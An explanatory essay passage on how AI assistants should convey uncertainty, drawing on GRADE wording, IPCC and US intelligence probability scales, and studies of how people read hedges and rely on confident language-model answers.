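| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference |
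| Moderate | X probably reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Reviewers can replace "probably" with "likely", and add "large" or "slightly" to show the size of the effect. They judge the size from the best estimate rather than the confidence interval, which the certainty level already takes into account. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the interval runs from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 4.2, and a change of 1 point matters to patients. If certainty is low, the right sentence is "The treatment may increase quality of life". Writing "The treatment makes no difference" would repeat the mistake DeepSeek V3 made about testing in schools.

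Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people about the wording, but 72% were specialists in review or guideline methods and only 13% were readers of reviews. The survey asked whether the statements were acceptable, not what people understood by them. For low certainty, 57% rejected "suggests", yet "the evidence suggests" remains an approved alternative to "may". Some respondents complained that "may" could equally mean "may not". In an old CIA survey, analysts most often took "may" to mean a 50% chance, which is not what low certainty means.

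The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), report authors describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood terms express probability, and authors normally use them only when confidence is high or very high. If they know only the direction of an effect, they give a confidence level without a likelihood. If they know even less, they describe only the evidence and the agreement.

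Two of the IPCC's other rules would suit an assistant well. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. They may also state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

US intelligence agencies separate likelihood and confidence more strictly. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to choose a likelihood term from a fixed list and bars them from putting a confidence level in the same sentence. The table compares this list with the IPCC's.

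| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

US intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". GRADE uses "likely" to describe the certainty of the evidence. For example, the claim that corticosteroids prevent more than 10 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients had a probability of about 95% when only sampling error was considered, but the certainty of the evidence was rated moderate. A GRADE reviewer would write that the drugs "probably" have this effect, and a reader who knew the intelligence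 scale would take that to mean a 55% to 80% chance. An assistant trained on all three kinds of document has seen the same word used in three ways, so developers need to choose one meaning.

### Why two scales confuse people

There is still a case for reporting a probability separately from the quality of the evidence, but the intelligence agencies' experience shows that separate scales can confuse both writers and readers. In a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University (NIU) found that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels measured, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that senior officials misunderstood the results. The rule about separate sentences was a response to those officials' complaints, but it did not end the confusion.

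One problem with rating likelihood and confidence separately is that the same facts affect both. NIU gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in this judgement. That is nonsense, because someone with so little to go on should not have said "almost certainly".

This is consistent with the earlier example of Brazil nuts and eye colour, where "almost certainly" and "nobody has studied it" went together well. The analyst rated her whole basis for the judgement, while the statement about eye colour described only the direct studies. An assistant can avoid the problem by saying what evidence exists, such as "one study of ten people" or "no direct studies", instead of adding "low confidence" to a probability.

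Climate scientists have had similar difficulties. *Confident, likely, or both?* describes criticism that the 2010 rules were applied inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth report, and that the differences between the rules' scales were still unclear.

### How people read probability words

Writers cannot rely on readers to know the official meanings of probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assign numbers to the probability terms. The readers' numbers differed significantly from the IPCC's, even when they had its guidelines to consult.

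A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in all 25 samples placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC did. The average reading of "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as under 10%, was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). A minority who gave very high numbers may have raised that average, so the typical reader was probably less far off.

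Putting numbers beside the words helps readers understand them. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them when given words alone, and 40% did when numbers were added. Most people still gave a different answer when they could see the range. One of the researchers thought that people's opinions had affected how they read the terms, so a person who doubted a forecast may have reported her own estimate of its chances.

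Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numerical range appears right beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people the terms from the US intelligence list in four formats. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets right after the word, compared with 32% when there were no numbers. A table that readers had to open, or a note that appeared when they pointed at the word, helped much less. An assistant should therefore write "unlikely (20–45%)" in the sentence itself rather than link to a glossary.

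Organizations could also change their definitions to fit ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that organizations' lists vary greatly and that few have been tested on readers. They built a new list from the numbers that people in the United States gave for each term. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched this list, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends both fitting definitions to usage and always printing the range, for example 60% to 85% for "likely".

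Medical terms can mislead even more. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pools 24 studies, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one person in 1,000, so an assistant that repeats the leaflet's wording may make the risk sound a hundred times larger than it is.

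These results support expressing confidence in numbers, but OpenAI's 2025 instructions told models to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. That default is reasonable, since a precise figure can suggest a calculation that nobody made, and the numbers models state are often unreliable. A rounded figure or a range reduces the first problem. Only better calibration can fix the second, because readers who are given a vague word instead will still attach some number to it.

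### How far users rely on what an assistant says

Readers often have to judge whether to believe an assistant's answer from its tone alone. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models with short explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

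The researchers then varied the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" when it was low. People's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. The models' internal confidence evidently contained useful information that their usual wording left out. But this remedy helps only to the extent that internal confidence predicts whether an answer is right.

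The wording of a hedge affects how readers respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, mostly because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

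When the evidence from research is thin, "It's not clear" is often more accurate than "I'm not sure", because the model may know the one small study on the question perfectly well. But if readers pay less attention to impersonal hedges, the assistant needs to add something more concrete, such as the number of people in the study.

Readers' interpretations of confidence wording also vary by language. *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms differed from the official meanings much more than British readers' did. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou found that models were overconfident in all five languages studied and that people relied heavily on confident answers. The models hedged most in Japanese, but people also relied on hedged answers significantly more in Japanese than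 in English. Translating an English hedge word for word could therefore produce a different level of caution in readers. For the same reason, the number of hedges in each language is a poor measure of safety.

### Whether models use hedges consistently

If a model always used "probably" for answers that were right 70% of the time, readers or software could learn what the model meant by it, even if people used the word differently. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this consistency on seven sets of questions, calculating how often each model was right when it used a given phrase. In their illustration, GPT-4o said "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of questions and was right in 20 of them, or about 65%.

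These rates were fairly stable within one set of questions. Using them to predict accuracy on the same kind of question gave an average calibration error of 8%. Using them on a different set gave an error of 18%, slightly worse than the 17% for confidence stated as a number. The order of the phrases also changed between sets, so a phrase that went with higher accuracy than another on law questions might go with lower accuracy on arithmetic. The average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

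Much of the change in a phrase's meaning followed the difficulty of the questions. When a whole subject was harder for a model, its answers were right less often whatever phrase it used, including "probably". This is roughly what one would expect if the model hedges its less reliable answers within each subject but does not adjust for the difficulty of the subject itself.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared each phrase used by 13 models, including some newer ones, with the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers. At first the models looked much more consistent, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13. But this analysis counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and when the researchers left it out, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.86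 to 0.39 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.88 to 0.27.

Many of these models reliably distinguish plain statements from hedged ones, but not "probably" from "possibly". Until that improves, software and readers should not rely much on the difference between one hedge and another. A developer might do better to train a model to use three or four phrases properly than to let it choose among dozens.

Simply asking models to hedge can help. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gave models difficult factual questions with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They used a small program to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score.

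| Model | Calibration error, without → with the instruction | AUROC, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly and GPT-5 hardly at all, so a developer cannot assume that the instruction will work for a given model. The scores also make the meaning of hedges look more settled than it is. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged sentences but discarded those far from the average, which left only about a quarter. They acknowledge that one person might reasonably read "I believe the answer is" as 30% and another as 70%.

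They also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, used the agreement among the answers to assign one of five confidence levels, and trained the model on sentences that larger models had written for that level. On a different set of questions, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The calibration error barely changed on the remaining questions from the set used in training, which were harder. Training can improve hedging, but this method teaches a model to match its stated confidence to the consistency of its answers, so a model that consistently repeats a common error would learn to state it without hedging.

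Another approach is to correct a writer's choice of words afterwards. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treats each confidence phrase as a range of probabilities and calculates how often to replace it with another. The resulting advice might be to change 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe". The researchers also applied the method to radiologists' reports. The advice is easy to understand, but it cannot identify which 30% to change, so it can correct average overconfidence without making hedges better at marking weak claims.

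### When a hedge is worth its cost

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on claims with weak support than on claims with strong support.

| Share of weak claims hedged | Share of strong claims hedged | Chance that a hedged claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the reader learns nothing from a hedge, because she already knew that half the claims were weak. A standard warning at the end of every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", may be true, but it also doesn't help her choose between the statin claim and the Brazil nut claim.

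Unneeded hedges can also harm users directly. Someone told that statins "may" lower LDL cholesterol might reasonably decide not to bother with them. Raters' mild dislike of hedging also gives developers a commercial reason to avoid it, but users do not always prefer the most confident assistant. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee found that expressing a medium level of uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better decisions than expressing high or low uncertainty.

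The IPCC's rule about overwhelming evidence seems right here. The assistant should state well-supported claims without hedging, so that readers notice the hedges that matter. A developer can check this by counting hedges separately for well-supported and weakly supported claims. A single count of all hedges would reward the assistant in the last row of the table.

### One answer in three forms

Suppose a user asks whether a single serving of Brazil nuts lowers LDL cholesterol for a month, and the assistant puts the chance at about 20%. That figure is an illustration, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

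| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "A single serving of Brazil nuts lowers LDL cholesterol for up to a month." |
| Probability only | "A single serving of Brazil nuts probably doesn't lower LDL cholesterol for a month. There is about a 20% chance that it does." |
| Probability with the basis in evidence | "A single serving of Brazil nuts probably doesn't lower LDL cholesterol for a month. There is about a 20% chance that it does. The claim comes from one study of ten healthy volunteers, and trials of eating the nuts regularly found no clear effect." |

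The bare claim presents what the study reported as established, so the reader would have no reason to trust it less than the claim about statins.

She can make a sensible decision about buying the nuts from the probability alone. But she cannot tell whether researchers tested the idea thoroughly and found little, or whether hardly anyone has tested it. She also cannot check the 20%, so she has to trust the assistant's judgement.

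The longest version lets her see that the evidence is thin, look up the study, and expect the answer to change if someone runs a larger trial. It also puts the probability and the evidence in separate sentences, as the intelligence rules require, and replaces a label such as "very low certainty" with facts that need no explanation. It gives her enough information to disagree if she thinks 20% is too low for a harmless food.

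GRADE's standard wording would give a different impression. If a rater graded the evidence as low, the sentence would be "A single serving of Brazil nuts may reduce LDL cholesterol". This is a fair summary of the study, but it leaves out the background knowledge that makes the effect improbable. Many readers would take it to mean an even chance. An assistant that uses GRADE's statements should add a probability whenever its own estimate differs much from what "may" or "probably" suggests.

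The extra sentence about the evidence can make readers too confident, because people tend to trust longer answers more. Several paragraphs of evidence could make a weak claim seem well researched, so the assistant should give only the one or two facts that matter most. For the statin question, "Statins lower LDL cholesterol" is enough unless the user asks about the evidence.
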